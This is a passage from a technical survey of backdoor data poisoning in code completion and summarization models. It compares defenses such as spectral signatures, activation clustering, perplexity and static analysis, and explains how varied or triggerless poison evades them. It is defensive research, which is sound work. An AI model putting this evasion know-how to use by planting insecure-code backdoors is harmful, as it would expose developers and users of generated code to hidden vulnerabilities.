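| GraCeFul | The suspect data and the model's weights | Perhaps, if the poisoned files change the model in a distinctive way |
| Fine-pruning | The model's weights and trusted clean code | Perhaps, at some cost in accuracy |

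CodeScan and CodeTracer have the best results on recent completion models, but both depend on someone recognizing the harm. KillBadCode, GraCeFul and fine-pruning can be used without knowing what the attacker wants, but the first two were tested on other tasks, and the fine-pruning results come from two small models in 2021. An attack that makes the model favor a particular library is especially hard to recognize as harmful because many developers would be happy with the suggestion. To notice the attack, a defender would have to know how often an unpoisoned model recommends the same library.

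## Whether poisoned files stand out in completion models

Spectral signatures and activation clustering don't require the defender to guess what the attacker wants, so they could in principle catch files that promote a paid library as easily as files that promote ECB. Researchers have tested them on poisoned completion models in three studies. In two, the researchers concluded that the methods failed. In the third, spectral signatures removed most of the poisoned files and few clean ones.

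### A defender with the attacker's own files

Schuster and colleagues gave their defender files from the attacker's own poisoning set, which no real defender has. The defender could use them to decide which of two clusters was the poisoned one and where to set the cutoff for spectral signatures. The researchers represented each file by the poisoned model's last hidden state.

The table gives the false positive rate first, then the recall.

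| Model, attack and insecure choice | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untargeted, ECB | 81.0% / 86.0% | 83.2% / 80.0% |
| GPT-2, untargeted, SSLv3 | 45.0% / 75.0% | 48.8% / 43.0% |
| GPT-2, targeted, ECB | 41.2% / 92.3% | 89.8% / 82.7% |
| GPT-2, targeted, SSLv3 | 42.9% / 73.0% | 57.2% / 57.0% |
| Pythia, untargeted, ECB | 87.5% / 100.0% | 54.8% / 39.0% |
| Pythia, untargeted, SSLv3 | 33.6% / 100.0% | 20.5% / 98.0% |
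| Pythia, targeted, ECB | 54.9% / 100.0% | 50.1% / 42.3% |
| Pythia, targeted, SSLv3 | 44.5% / 99.7% | 17.8% / 100.0% |

In six of the eight tests, spectral signatures flagged a smaller share of the poisoned files than of the clean ones, whereas picking files at random would flag about the same share of each. The worst case is the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, where the filter kept 10.2% of the clean files and 17.3% of the poisoned ones. If 2% of a defender's files were poisoned at the start, the filter would discard almost 90% of the data, and 3.3% of the remaining files would be poisoned.

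Activation clustering flagged a larger share of the poisoned files in every test, but its recall can hardly fall below 50%, because a defender who already holds some of the poisoned files will choose the cluster that contains most of them. In the untargeted ECB attack on Pythia, the chosen cluster contained all the poisoned files and 87.5% of the clean ones. Even the best split, for the untargeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia, put a third of the clean files in the chosen cluster.

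The best result in the table is for spectral signatures on the targeted SSLv3 attack against Pythia, where the filter caught every poisoned file and flagged 17.8% of the clean ones. The result for the untargeted version came close. Schuster and colleagues conclude that either defense would discard much of the legitimate corpus and still keep many poisoned files, but these two results don't fit the claim about keeping poisoned files. A false positive rate of 17.8% is still high for a large corpus with little poison in it, but the poisoned files clearly stood out, even though the model has no classes.

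The SSLv3 files stood out on Pythia and the ECB files did not, even though the model and the filter were the same. One difference is that the SSLv3 attack worked on Pythia, whereas the untargeted ECB attack almost never made ECB the first suggestion. The researchers also added the line `import ssl` to the top of every SSLv3 file and had no equivalent for ECB, so the SSLv3 files had one more thing in common. Neither difference can fully explain the result, because the SSLv3 attack also worked on GPT-2 with the same extra line, and spectral signatures still missed 57% of the untargeted SSLv3 files there.

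### A replication with forty files

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated both tests on their CodeBreaker attack, which disguises insecure code so that vulnerability scanners miss it. They used CodeGen, a completion model from Salesforce, and the Flask template flaw. They took 20 bad files and 20 good ones from the attacker's set. Each good file in such a set is nearly identical to a bad one, but has the safe code and no trigger.

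Activation clustering flagged 17 of 20 poisoned files and 17 of 20 clean ones, so its recall and false positive rate were both 85%. The other cluster held the remaining three of each, so the defender would have done equally badly by flagging that one instead. Spectral signatures flagged 14 of the poisoned files (70% recall) and 16 of the clean ones (an 80% false positive rate).

With 20 files of each kind, these percentages are very rough. For a recall of 14 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 88%, so a difference between 14 and 16 files could easily be chance. The sample is large enough to rule out a clean separation between the twins, but too small to distinguish a useless filter from a mildly useful one.

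The false positive rate for spectral signatures is also hard to interpret. The filter flagged 30 of the 40 files, the number given by Tran and colleagues' rule of removing 1.5 times the poisoned share when half the files are poisoned. If the cutoff came from that rule, even a perfect ranking would have flagged ten of the 20 good files, a false positive rate of 50%. A random ranking would have given 75% on average. The observed 80% is close to chance, as Yan and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't predict the rate in a real corpus, where poison is rare and the rule flags few files.

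The comparison also included no ordinary files. The test measures whether a model represents a poisoned file differently from the clean version of the same file, which is a harder question than whether the poisoned file stands out among 80,000 unrelated files.

### A test in which the filter worked

Rubel and colleagues ran spectral signatures on the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model after fine-tuning it on roughly three gigabytes of Python mixed with poisoned files. They followed Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi in searching the whole data set at once. Each file's representation was the average of the last hidden layer over all its tokens. They scored files longer than the model's 2,048-token limit in chunks and kept each file's highest score. Their defender had none of the attacker's files and needed only a guess at the poisoning rate.

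The ten attacks tested are of three kinds, and all use an added trigger, usually a license or copyright comment. In the identity-map attacks, the model learns to copy one word from the trigger into the insecure code. In the directional-map attacks, it learns to derive that word from a different word in the trigger. In both kinds, the word changes from one poisoned file to the next, so scanners rarely recognize the insecure code. In the prompt-indexing attack, numbers in the trigger specify which words of the prompt the model should suggest, and the whole completion varies.

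The table uses one singular vector. Some of its figures follow from the precision that Rubel and colleagues report.

| Attack and insecure completion | Attack success rate | Recall after removing 2% of the data | Data removed for 80% recall | Data removed for 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity map, access to files in any directory | 66% | 56% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Identity map, low iteration count | 68% | 61% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
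| Identity map, SQL injection | 6% | 62% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Directional map, access to files in any directory | 64% | 58% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Directional map, low iteration count | 1% | 64% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Directional map, unsafe loading of YAML files | 41% | 62% | 2.6% | 85.5% |
| Directional map, ECB | 57% | 63% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Directional map, no certificate check | 17% | 66% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Directional map, Flask template flaw | 1% | 59% | 2.9% | 14.0% |
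| Prompt indexing | At most 23% | 31% | 67.1% | 99.99% |

In nine of the ten attacks, discarding 2% of the data removed more than half of the poison, and discarding about 3% removed 80%. The first result is better than it seems, because even a perfect ranking could have removed at most 80% of the poison by discarding 2% of the data. Rubel and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 2%, but their precision figures imply that about 2.5% of the examined data was poisoned.

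The false positive rate was far lower than in the 2021 results. For the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, Schuster and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 83.2% at 80% recall. At the same recall, the rate for the ECB attack on CodeGen was about 0.5%. It ranged from 0.5% to 1.3% across the nine attacks.

Using two, five, seven or ten singular vectors instead of one mostly changed the results by no more than two percentage points, whereas in the tests on method naming and summarization, the number of vectors could decide whether the filter worked. Even for the prompt-indexing attack, using more vectors only lowered the share of data that had to be removed to reach 80% recall from 67% to around 60%.

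It is surprising that one vector was enough. Under the covariance formula for pooled data, a group that makes up 2.5% of the corpus adds only about 0.024 times the squared gap between the means to the variance along the line joining them. To determine the top direction alone, the poisoned files would have to lie about six standard deviations from the clean files, measured along the direction in which clean files vary most. Either the poisoned files were that far out, or they lay at one end of a direction in which clean files already varied.

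As in the tests on method naming, the filter's success depended little on whether the attack succeeded. In the directional-map attacks on the iteration count and the Flask template, the model produced the insecure code only 1% of the time, yet the filter still caught about 60% of the poisoned files by removing 2% of the data.

### Many copies of the same file

After looking at individual files, Rubel and colleagues suspected that the filter was flagging near-duplicates rather than finding the backdoor. For each of the first nine attacks, they had made the poison by copying each of just 40 source files about 210 times and varying the details. They left about one copy in seven unchanged, with the safe code and no trigger. These harmless copies had outlier scores much like those of the poisoned copies, while some clean files that happened to contain the trigger had very low scores.

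One experiment tested whether poisoned files still stand out when the data set has almost no near-duplicates. The poison was made by inserting the relevant functions into host files that were all different, rather than by copying whole files. Removing the top-ranked 2% of the data caught only about 1.6% of the poison, slightly worse than chance, and catching 80% of it required removing 86% of the data. Four of the six attacks built this way still worked, with success rates between 46% and 64%. Avoiding near-duplicates therefore removed most of the trace that made poisoned files stand out, but the backdoor could still work.

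Perplexity, a much simpler score than spectral signatures, gave similar results. It is the exponential of a model's average loss on a text, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. Removing the 2% of files with the lowest perplexity under the poisoned model caught between 47% and 60% of the poisoned files in the first nine attacks, nearly as many as spectral signatures did. On the data without near-duplicates, it caught 1%.

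Filtering by perplexity under a clean model caught at most 3.2% of the poisoned files. Rubel and colleagues expected the random words to make these files less predictable, so this time they removed the least predictable 2% of files. But a few odd tokens hardly affect the average over a file of hundreds or thousands. The poisoned files were therefore not especially unusual under a clean model, and became conspicuously predictable only after a model had trained on a couple of hundred versions of each.

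Copying may also explain the result for the prompt-indexing attack. The researchers made its poison from 120 source files with 70 copies each and added a different line of random words to each copy, so the poisoned files had fewer near-duplicates, and those were less alike. The attack's varied output could also explain the result, since a filter might depend on the poisoned files having a completion in common. The experiment changed the output and the copying together, so it can't separate their effects.

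If the filter mainly finds copies, a defender could more easily remove the same files before training with a near-duplicate detector, which doesn't require inspecting a model. Rubel and colleagues agree that this would mitigate their main attacks. An attacker who varies the files more would escape both defenses.

The near-duplicate result also removes much of the apparent conflict with CodeBreaker. Rubel and colleagues found that a poisoned file and its unaltered version get similar scores. Yan and colleagues compared poisoned files only with their unaltered versions, and their filter couldn't tell them apart. Both studies therefore indicate that the trigger and the insecure code don't by themselves make a file stand out.

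### Rarer poison and newer models

Recent tests have used much lower poisoning rates. Gao and colleagues poisoned only 0.025% of the files in most of their attacks on CodeGen, about a hundredth of the rate in Rubel and colleagues' experiments. Gao's group tried both k-means and spectral clustering, which groups files by a network of similarities and is a different method from spectral signatures. Neither k-means nor spectral clustering could separate the poisoned files from the clean ones.

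*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports a test of spectral signatures on models that summarize code, with 8 poisoned samples in 10,000 and then 20 in 300,000. Earlier tests on this task had used rates of 1% or more. The paper concludes that the field urgently needs defenses that can remove a few poisoned samples from a large data set.

At a 1% poisoning rate, the filter can still find poison with a more modern model. Le and colleagues tested it on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which is decoder-only like GPT-2 and CodeGen, meaning it reads and writes text as a single left-to-right sequence. After filtering, between 99.91% and 99.96% of the remaining data was clean, which implies that the filter caught more than 90% of the poisoned functions for each of the fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers. The decoder-only design alone therefore doesn't explain the failures on GPT-2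 and CodeGen. However, this was again a summarization task, and every poisoned function had the same false summary.

There is little evidence on large completion models. Rubel and colleagues also attacked versions of CodeGen with about two and six billion parameters, but ran spectral signatures only on the smallest version. Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on larger models, but that scanner doesn't look for poisoned files. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these. A larger model could memorize copies more thoroughly, making them easier to find, or it could represent a subtle change in so many ways that no single direction reveals it. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

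### Why the results disagree

The tests of spectral signatures on completion models differ in several ways at once. The table's results for Rubel and colleagues' main data cover the nine attacks other than prompt indexing.

| Study | Poisoned share of files examined | Near-duplicates | Representation | False positive rate / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Not stated | Up to 3 versions of each source file | Last hidden state | 17.8–89.8% / 39–100% |
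| Yan and colleagues (CodeBreaker) | 50% | Clean twins of the poisoned files | Last hidden state | 80% / 70% |
| Rubel and colleagues, main data | About 2.5% | About 210 copies of each source file | Last hidden layer, averaged over tokens | 0.5–1.3% / 80% |
| Rubel and colleagues, varied files | About 2% | Almost none | Last hidden layer, averaged over tokens | About 86% / 80% |

Prior knowledge can't explain the pattern, because the defenders who had the attacker's own files did worse than the one who only guessed the poisoning rate.

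The number of near-duplicates is the best-supported explanation for whether poisoned files stand out. It is the only factor that a study of completion models varied while keeping the model, the filter and the approximate poisoning rate the same, and the filter went from very good to useless when it changed. It also fits the comparison between studies, since Schuster and colleagues made at most three versions of a file. But it doesn't explain why their SSLv3 files stood out on Pythia with no more copies than the ECB files had.

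Even Rubel and colleagues' comparison changed more than the number of copies. The new poisoned files consisted mostly of unrelated host code, and the researchers worry that inserting functions into random files produced untypical programs. This matters because they averaged the hidden states over the whole file. If the trigger and insecure code change the hidden states at 20 of 2,048 positions, averaging reduces the change to about 1% of its original size (a little more if later positions also react). Two hundred copies of one file still have almost the same average, whereas a poisoned function in an unrelated file barely changes that file's average. A representation taken only from the tokens near the insecure code might have exposed the poison. The choice of representation mattered in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's experiments on method naming, where one exposed nearly all the poison and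 another almost none. But none of the studies of completion models compares ways of pooling, so the effect of pooling in these models is unknown.

Some results look poor because of the chosen cutoff. In Schuster and colleagues' untargeted ECB test on GPT-2, the filter flagged at least 80% of the files, whatever the mix of clean and poisoned ones. A rule that removes 1.5 times the poisoned share would flag that many only if more than half of the files were poisoned, so the cutoff was far looser than a defender would choose for a real corpus. In Rubel and colleagues' attack on YAML loading, the same ranking gives a false positive rate of 0.6% at 80% recall and 85% at full recall, so reporting only the full-recall result would make the method appear to fail.

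A stricter cutoff would probably not have made the filter work on GPT-2. When recall is below the false positive rate, the ranking is useful only if some poisoned files are near the top and many of the others are near the bottom. That is possible, but Schuster and colleagues report only one cutoff per test.

The poisoning rate probably matters too. Clustering failed on completion models when only 0.025% of the files were poisoned. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), which tests poison without a trigger, found that detection improved in two of three models as the rate rose from 5% to 20%. But the data without near-duplicates had roughly the same poisoning rate as Rubel and colleagues' main data, so a rate of about 2% was not enough to make the poison visible.

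None of these studies isolates the causes. A cleaner experiment would repeatedly poison the same completion model, keeping the number of poisoned files and the insecure code fixed and varying only how many source files the poisoned files were made from. It would compare averaged representations with ones taken at the insecure code, and report the whole ranking instead of a single cutoff. Repeating it at poisoning rates of 2%, 0.2% and 0.02% would show how quickly poisoned files become harder to detect as they become rarer.

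## Whether the trace comes from the trigger or from the insecure code

A filter that finds poisoned files must be responding to something they have in common. They may share a trigger, and they may also share an output, such as the same false summary or insecure call. If the trace comes from the trigger, a defender can look for it in any model that reads the trigger, and the lack of a target class makes detection less convenient but doesn't prevent it. If the trace comes from the shared output, the filter still depends on something much like a target label, and an attacker could hide the poison by varying the vulnerable code.

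One way to test whether the trace comes from the trigger or from the insecure code is to remove the trigger, as Cristina Improta did in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*.

### Poison without a trigger

Improta's models write Python code from English descriptions, so each training sample pairs a description with a snippet. To poison a sample, Improta kept the description, without adding a trigger, and replaced the secure snippet with an insecure one that does the same job. For example, if the description asks for an encrypted connection, the new snippet might skip the certificate check. The insecure code varies because the data covers many kinds of vulnerability.

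The training set had about 1,200 samples, and the poisoning rate rose from 0% to 20% in steps of 60 samples. Improta tested CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. In each model, an encoder reads the description and a decoder writes the code.

The paper scores each defense by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It reaches 1 only when a defense flags every poisoned sample and no clean ones, and it is low if either number is low. The last two rows of this table show what a defender would score by guessing and are not from the paper.

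| Method | 5% poisoned | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Static analysis | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Flagging 10% of samples at random | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Flagging every sample | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

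Activation clustering peaked at 0.40 on AST-T5 and 0.34 on CodeT5+, hardly better than flagging every sample when 20% are poisoned. It also raised many false alarms on clean data, although the rate varied among the four versions Improta tried. For CodeT5+, one version flagged 61% of the clean samples and another flagged only 1%. The version that flagged 61% had picked the larger of its two clusters, whereas Chen and colleagues' size test recommends picking the smaller.

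Improta concludes that triggerless poison leaves no distinct pattern in the representations, but the CodeT5+ results don't quite fit that conclusion. The precision and recall figures imply that the spectral filter flagged about 10% of the samples in nearly every run. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it caught about 17 of the 60 poisoned samples, while flagging the same number at random would have caught six. The filter did not improve as the poison became more common, although the paper interprets the rising F1 as improvement. At every rate, the flagged samples were two to three times as likely to be poisoned as a random sample, and F1 rose mainly because there was more poison to find.

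The poisoned samples stood out on CodeT5+, but the cause may not have been the poison. Improta could only poison samples whose task has an insecure solution, and at the 20% rate, 240 of the roughly 275 such samples in the training data were poisoned. The poisoned samples therefore differed from the clean ones in subject, and the filter could have been detecting that difference. The difference in subject also makes CodeBERT's result at that rate easier to explain. The filter caught about five of the 240 poisoned samples, far fewer than the 24 expected by chance, which suggests that their descriptions were unusually typical of the data. Scoring the same samples with a model trained on the secure versions would settle the matter, because any remaining difference could not come from poisoning.

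### Reading the code instead of the model

The static analyzer, Semgrep, did much better. It compares source code with a list of patterns for known vulnerabilities and doesn't need a model. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it flagged 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and 80 clean ones. At 20%, it flagged 149 of the 240 poisoned samples and only 38 clean ones.

Semgrep's recall stayed between 58% and 62%, so here too F1 rose mostly because poison became more common. False alarms fell from 91 with no poison to 38 at the highest poisoning rate, probably because the attack had replaced many of the secure snippets that caused them. If so, about 22% of the replaced snippets had matched a rule while they were still secure, compared with 4% of the other clean samples. Semgrep often flags code that performs a dangerous operation safely.

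If a defender used a detector with 60% recall and a 7% false positive rate on a corpus poisoned at the 0.2% rate in Aghakhani and colleagues' attack, fewer than 2% of the flagged files would be poisoned.

Static analysis also depends on the insecure code having a recognizable form. Rubel and colleagues ran Semgrep on seven sets of 2,800 altered files. When the insecure code appeared in plain form, Semgrep flagged at least 1,120 files in every set and nearly all of them in some. When one word of the insecure code varied from file to file, Semgrep flagged no files in five of the sets. It flagged 80 in each of the other two, but only because of unrelated code already there. Varying the insecure code therefore hides it from a tool that analyzes the code, but these results don't show whether it also hides it from a filter that analyzes representations.

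### Whether the models learned the poison

A model that didn't learn from the poisoned examples can't show a learned trace of them. Improta reports how closely the generated code matched a reference solution, but not how often that code was vulnerable.

An earlier study of the same attack, *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2023), partly fills this gap. It used a smaller version of the data set, with 823 descriptions, and checked the generated code by hand. When the training data wasn't poisoned, none of the code was vulnerable. With 20 poisoned samples, or 2.9% of the training data, 33% to 41% of CodeT5+'s snippets and 12% to 33% of CodeBERT's were vulnerable, depending on the type of flaw. With less than 6% of the data poisoned, the highest attack success rate was about 81%.

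The later CodeT5+ model was trained on at least 60 poisoned samples, more than Cotroneo and colleagues used in any of their 2023 experiments, so it probably learned the attack. This isn't certain, because the 2023 experiments injected one group of vulnerabilities at a time and the later ones appear to mix them. The 2023 study didn't include AST-T5.

CodeBERT's code scored about 10 out of 100 for similarity to the reference solutions, while the other two models scored 46 and 48. In 2023, CodeBERT had written vulnerable code about a quarter of the time on average. The later version barely wrote code, so a filter's failure on it is weak evidence about triggerless poison.

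The study also has no comparison run with a trigger. The filters that found poison in method naming and code summarization had at least 300,000 training samples. This study's filter had about 1,200, and the representations of at least two of the models have 768 dimensions, so the estimated directions of variation must be noisy. If Improta had added a marker to the same samples and the filter had found them, the missing trigger would clearly explain the original failure. Without that test, we can't rule out that the filter would have failed with a trigger too.

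### Which half of the sample the filter reads

A more basic problem is that Improta's spectral filter used the encoder's output. The encoder reads only the description, the half of the sample that the attacker left unchanged. The decoder learns to write the insecure code, which can affect the encoder only indirectly, through training. The filter is therefore a poor test of whether insecure code leaves a trace.

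Yang and colleagues' results are the best evidence that the trace comes from the trigger. All their poisoned functions had the same false summary, yet the filter caught most of those with added dead code and few of those with renamed variables. But the same limitation applies, because they too used encoder output, which covers the function and its trigger but not the summary, so the shared summary could not show up directly.

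Their result does show that a learned backdoor can be nearly undetectable by the filter. Without a defense, the CodeBERT model produced the false summary for 98.5% of the functions with renamed variables. The encoder's output must have contained a signal that determined which summary the decoder produced, but that signal was too weak to appear in the few directions the filter examined.

A representation taken nearer the output is more likely to reflect an output that the poisoned samples share. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried context vectors, which are nearer the output because the decoder uses a new one for each word it writes. In their experiments, the filter rarely needed a shared output. At a poisoning rate of 5%, context vectors exposed at least 96% of the poison when the samples shared an output. When the output varied, they still exposed at least 92% in every test but one, where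 they exposed 6.7%.

The two representation-based defenses can also be run on decoder-only models. Schuster and colleagues ran both on GPT-2, and Rubel and colleagues ran spectral signatures on CodeGen. Improta chose encoder-decoder models on the mistaken grounds that the defenses work only on these. Decoder-only models are better suited to this question because they read the whole file as one sequence, so a single representation can reflect both the trigger and the insecure code. They are also the models that developers use for completion.

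### Triggers and outputs compared

The next table groups the spectral signature results by what the poisoned samples had in common. The figures are recall unless marked otherwise. The naming and summarization tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, and the naming figures are from the better of the two main representations. "Varied" outputs may still share some words.

| Trigger | Same output in every poisoned sample | Varied output |
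|---|---|---|
| Repeated marker | Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi: 97–100%. Yang and colleagues: 89–95% | Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi: 97–100%. Rubel and colleagues: 56–66% after removing 2% of the data, but about 2% without near-duplicates |
| Varied marker | Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi: 96–100%. Yang and colleagues: 75–95% for random dead code, 1–30% for renamed variables | Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi: 93–100%. Rubel and colleagues, prompt indexing: 31% after removing 2% of the data |
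| Ordinary coding context | Schuster and colleagues: 39–100%, with false positive rates of 18–90% | Empty |
| None | Empty | Improta: F1 of at most 0.34 |

The two empty cells matter because they resemble what an attacker targeting public code would probably do. The CodeScan tests included triggerless attacks with a fixed insecure completion, but CodeScan examines a finished model rather than its training files. Newer attacks tend to use varied or stylistic triggers, such as the coding style in *Poison with Style* (2026), which puts them further from the top row, where the filters work best.

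The bottom two rows also differ only slightly. A description that asks for an encrypted connection works much like a line of code that calls for an encryption mode, since both cue the model to write insecure code. The difference is that Schuster and colleagues inserted lines to create the context, while Improta used existing descriptions.

Two comparisons in the table suggest that the trace comes from the trigger. In the naming tests, recall barely changed when the output stopped being identical. In the tests with one shared summary, recall fell sharply when the trigger changed from added code to renamed variables, although Le and colleagues found the opposite order under their usual settings. Variety alone doesn't explain the drop, because the random dead code also varied, though its pieces still resembled one another.

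People searching by eye relied on the same resemblance. Yang and colleagues asked three experienced Python programmers to look for poisoned functions in samples of 375. They found all the functions with the fixed trigger, 89% of those with random dead code and about 4% of those with renamed variables. One programmer noticed a repeated exception statement and used the editor's search function to find the rest.

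The results from completion models give less support to the idea that the trace comes from the trigger. Rubel and colleagues tried to detect the trigger directly with a score based on the sharpest jump in perplexity from one token to the next. Most of the trigger was the same in every poisoned file, so the model should have learned to predict all of it well except the one word that varied. The score was almost useless, since catching 80% of the poison meant removing more than half of the data. Ordinary code probably has many such jumps too, for example at new names and strings. The spectral filter found most of the poison in these experiments, but it stopped finding it once the poisoned files were no longer near-duplicates, even though they still contained the trigger.

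A shared insecure completion was not enough for detection either. In each of Schuster and colleagues' attacks, all the poisoned files promoted the same insecure choice, and the representations covered it, yet the spectral filter did worse than chance in most of the tests. A single insecure word may be too small a part of a long file to show up in the representations.

The naming and summarization results therefore suggest that the trace comes from the trigger, or more exactly, from similar code added to the input. Rubel and colleagues' results support a third cause, the copying of whole files. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that an insecure completion is not enough by itself to leave a trace. Improta's results are consistent with a trace from the trigger, but they would be much the same if insecure code left a trace in the decoder, which the spectral filter didn't examine. On this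 evidence, the trace depends more on repetition in the text the model reads than on a shared output. An attack that avoids this repetition is probably hard to detect with these filters, whether or not the model has classes.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would use a completion model that reads from left to right, and would make each poisoned file from a different source file so that copying couldn't produce the trace. It would use six poisoned data sets, one for each combination of marker (repeated, varied or absent) and insecure code (fixed or varied). Researchers would train a model on each set and measure the attack success rate, so that they don't mistake a failed attack for a successful one that left no trace.

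They would then score files the model had not trained on. Some would contain the marker and the insecure code, some the marker with safe code, some the insecure code alone, and some neither. In a left-to-right model, the representation at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A representation taken just before the insecure code can therefore reflect the marker but not the code, while one taken just after it can reflect both.

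If the trigger causes the trace, files containing it should stand out before the insecure code begins, even when safe code follows. If the insecure code causes the trace, files should stand out only once that code begins, with or without the trigger, and the effect should weaken when the insecure code varies. If the trace comes from the learned link between the two, only files with both would stand out. Scoring the same files with an unpoisoned model would show whether they are unusual even without poisoning.

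## Whether removing most poisoned files removes the backdoor

Even if a filter finds most of the poisoned files, the developer loses the clean files the filter flags by mistake and still trains on the poisoned files it misses. The loss of clean files is easy to calculate. The effect of the missed files depends on how many poisoned files a model needs to learn the backdoor, which is harder to establish.

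### False alarms among 80,000 files

Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 160 poisoned files and 79,840 clean ones. The table shows what would happen to that corpus if filters had the same false positive rates and recall as in three tests on other completion models. The Pythia and GPT-2 rates date from 2021, and the CodeGen rates come from Rubel and colleagues.

| Source of the rates | False positive rate / recall | Clean files flagged | Precision | Poisoned files left |
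|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, Pythia, targeted SSLv3 | 17.8% / 100% | 14,200 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Activation clustering, GPT-2, untargeted SSLv3 | 45% / 75% | 35,900 | 0.3% | 40 |
| Spectral signatures, CodeGen, ECB | 0.5% / 80% | 400 | 24% | 32 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from other corpora with different attacks and shares of poison. The CodeGen row is probably too favorable, because Rubel and colleagues made about 210 near-copies of each source file, which helped the filter, whereas Aghakhani and colleagues made 16.

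With the Pythia rates, the filter catches every poisoned file, but about 99 of every 100 flagged files are clean. At one minute per file, checking them all would take one person about six working weeks. With the GPT-2 rates, the developer would delete almost half the corpus and still train on 40 poisoned files.

A developer with plenty of data might delete every file the filter flags without checking any. Aghakhani and colleagues had collected 614,901 public code files and needed only 80,000 for fine-tuning, so they could easily have replaced 14,200 of those. Discarding data also seems to do little general harm. When Le and colleagues removed 10% or 15% of their training functions, the quality score of the resulting summaries changed by only about one point on a 100-point scale. The replacement files would need screening too, since they come from the same public sources. Still, as far as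 a model's overall quality is concerned, deleting all flagged files is a good reply to the objection about false alarms.

This reply is weaker for the security-sensitive code that the attacker targets. Flask's `send_from_directory` function is the safe way to send a user a file from a chosen folder. In about two-fifths of their repositories, Aghakhani and colleagues found only 88 files that called it. At that rate, a corpus of 80,000 files would contain about 30. An attacker makes poisoned files by altering files like these, and in the CodeBreaker test the filter failed to separate poisoned files from their clean twins. If the same thing happened here, the filter would flag the 30 clean files about as often as the poisoned ones. The corpus would then contain fewer examples of both kinds, but insecure examples would outnumber safe ones by about the same ratio as before. This loss would barely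 change the overall false positive rate, because 30 files are less than 0.04% of the corpus.

### Adding clean files and removing poisoned ones

Two studies of completion models varied the poisoning rate. In one, Aghakhani and colleagues halved the rate by keeping the same 160 poisoned files and adding clean ones until the corpus had doubled to 160,000 files. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of ten suggestions contained the insecure completion, and averaged the results over four vulnerabilities and three epochs (passes through the training data). The success rate fell only from 41.9% to 36.3% for the plainest attack, and from 20.4% to 20.0% for an attack that hides part of the insecure code.

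For one vulnerability, the unsafe sending of files, Aghakhani and colleagues tripled the corpus to 240,000 files, so that only 0.067% of it was poisoned. The plain attack's best result across the three epochs was 77.5%, compared with 80% in the original corpus. The researchers were not surprised, because large language models are known to memorize rare training examples.

Rubel and colleagues instead varied the number of poisoned files and kept the clean corpus the same. The table shows what share of all completions were insecure when the prompt contained the trigger, for attacks in which the model copies a word from the trigger.

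| Insecure completion | No poison | 0.2% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files in any directory | 3% | 13% | 64% | 66% |
| Low iteration count | 0% | 32% | 65% | 68% |
| SQL injection | 3% | 11% | 7% | 6% |

The SQL attack never clearly worked. The other two were almost as successful at 1% as at 2%, but much weaker at 0.2%.

Aghakhani and colleagues halved the poisoning rate without removing any poisoned files, and their attack survived. In Rubel and colleagues' experiment, the attacks lost most of their effectiveness when the rate fell from 1% to 0.2%. Both results make sense if the number of poisoned files matters more than their share of the corpus. A filter removes poisoned files, so Rubel and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to what filtering would do.

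If 2% of the corpus is poisoned, a filter with 60% recall leaves about 0.8% poisoned, and one with 80% recall leaves about 0.4%. Judging by the table, the filter with 60% recall would barely weaken the two working attacks. With 80% recall, their success rates would probably fall between the figures for 0.2% and 1% poisoning, which are far apart. The defender would need 90% recall to reach 0.2%, and at that level the iteration-count attack still succeeded about a third of the time.

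This is an inference, because Rubel and colleagues did not retrain their models on the filtered data. The surviving files might also differ from a smaller poisoned set made from scratch. A filter that responds to near-copies could remove every copy of 32 source files and miss every copy of the other eight. That would leave 1,680 files, the same number as 42 copies of each of the 40 source files, but with much less variety, so the model might learn less from them.

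Other attacks need far fewer files. In the 2026 tests of CodeTracer, most attacks planted only 20 files and still worked to some degree, so the 32 or 40 files left in the false-alarm example could be more than enough. Filtering can work when it is nearly complete. In the same tests, removing at least 97% of the poisoned files almost eliminated the backdoors.

### Retraining after an incomplete filter

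Le and colleagues did retrain after filtering with spectral signatures, although their models summarized code rather than completing it. In their Qwen2.5-Coder test with a 1% poisoning rate, more than 99.9% of the data left after filtering was clean. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

| Trigger | Ten singular vectors | Fifty singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 100% |
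| Grammatical | 100% | 50% |
| Adaptive | 25% | 12.5% |

Even with so little poison left, the fixed trigger always worked. For the grammatical trigger, the share of clean data was 99.9568% with both settings, but the attack succeeded twice as often on one model as on the other. This fits the weak link between recall and remaining attack success that Le and colleagues found in older models. However, all six success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests they come from very few test inputs, so the difference between the two settings could be chance.

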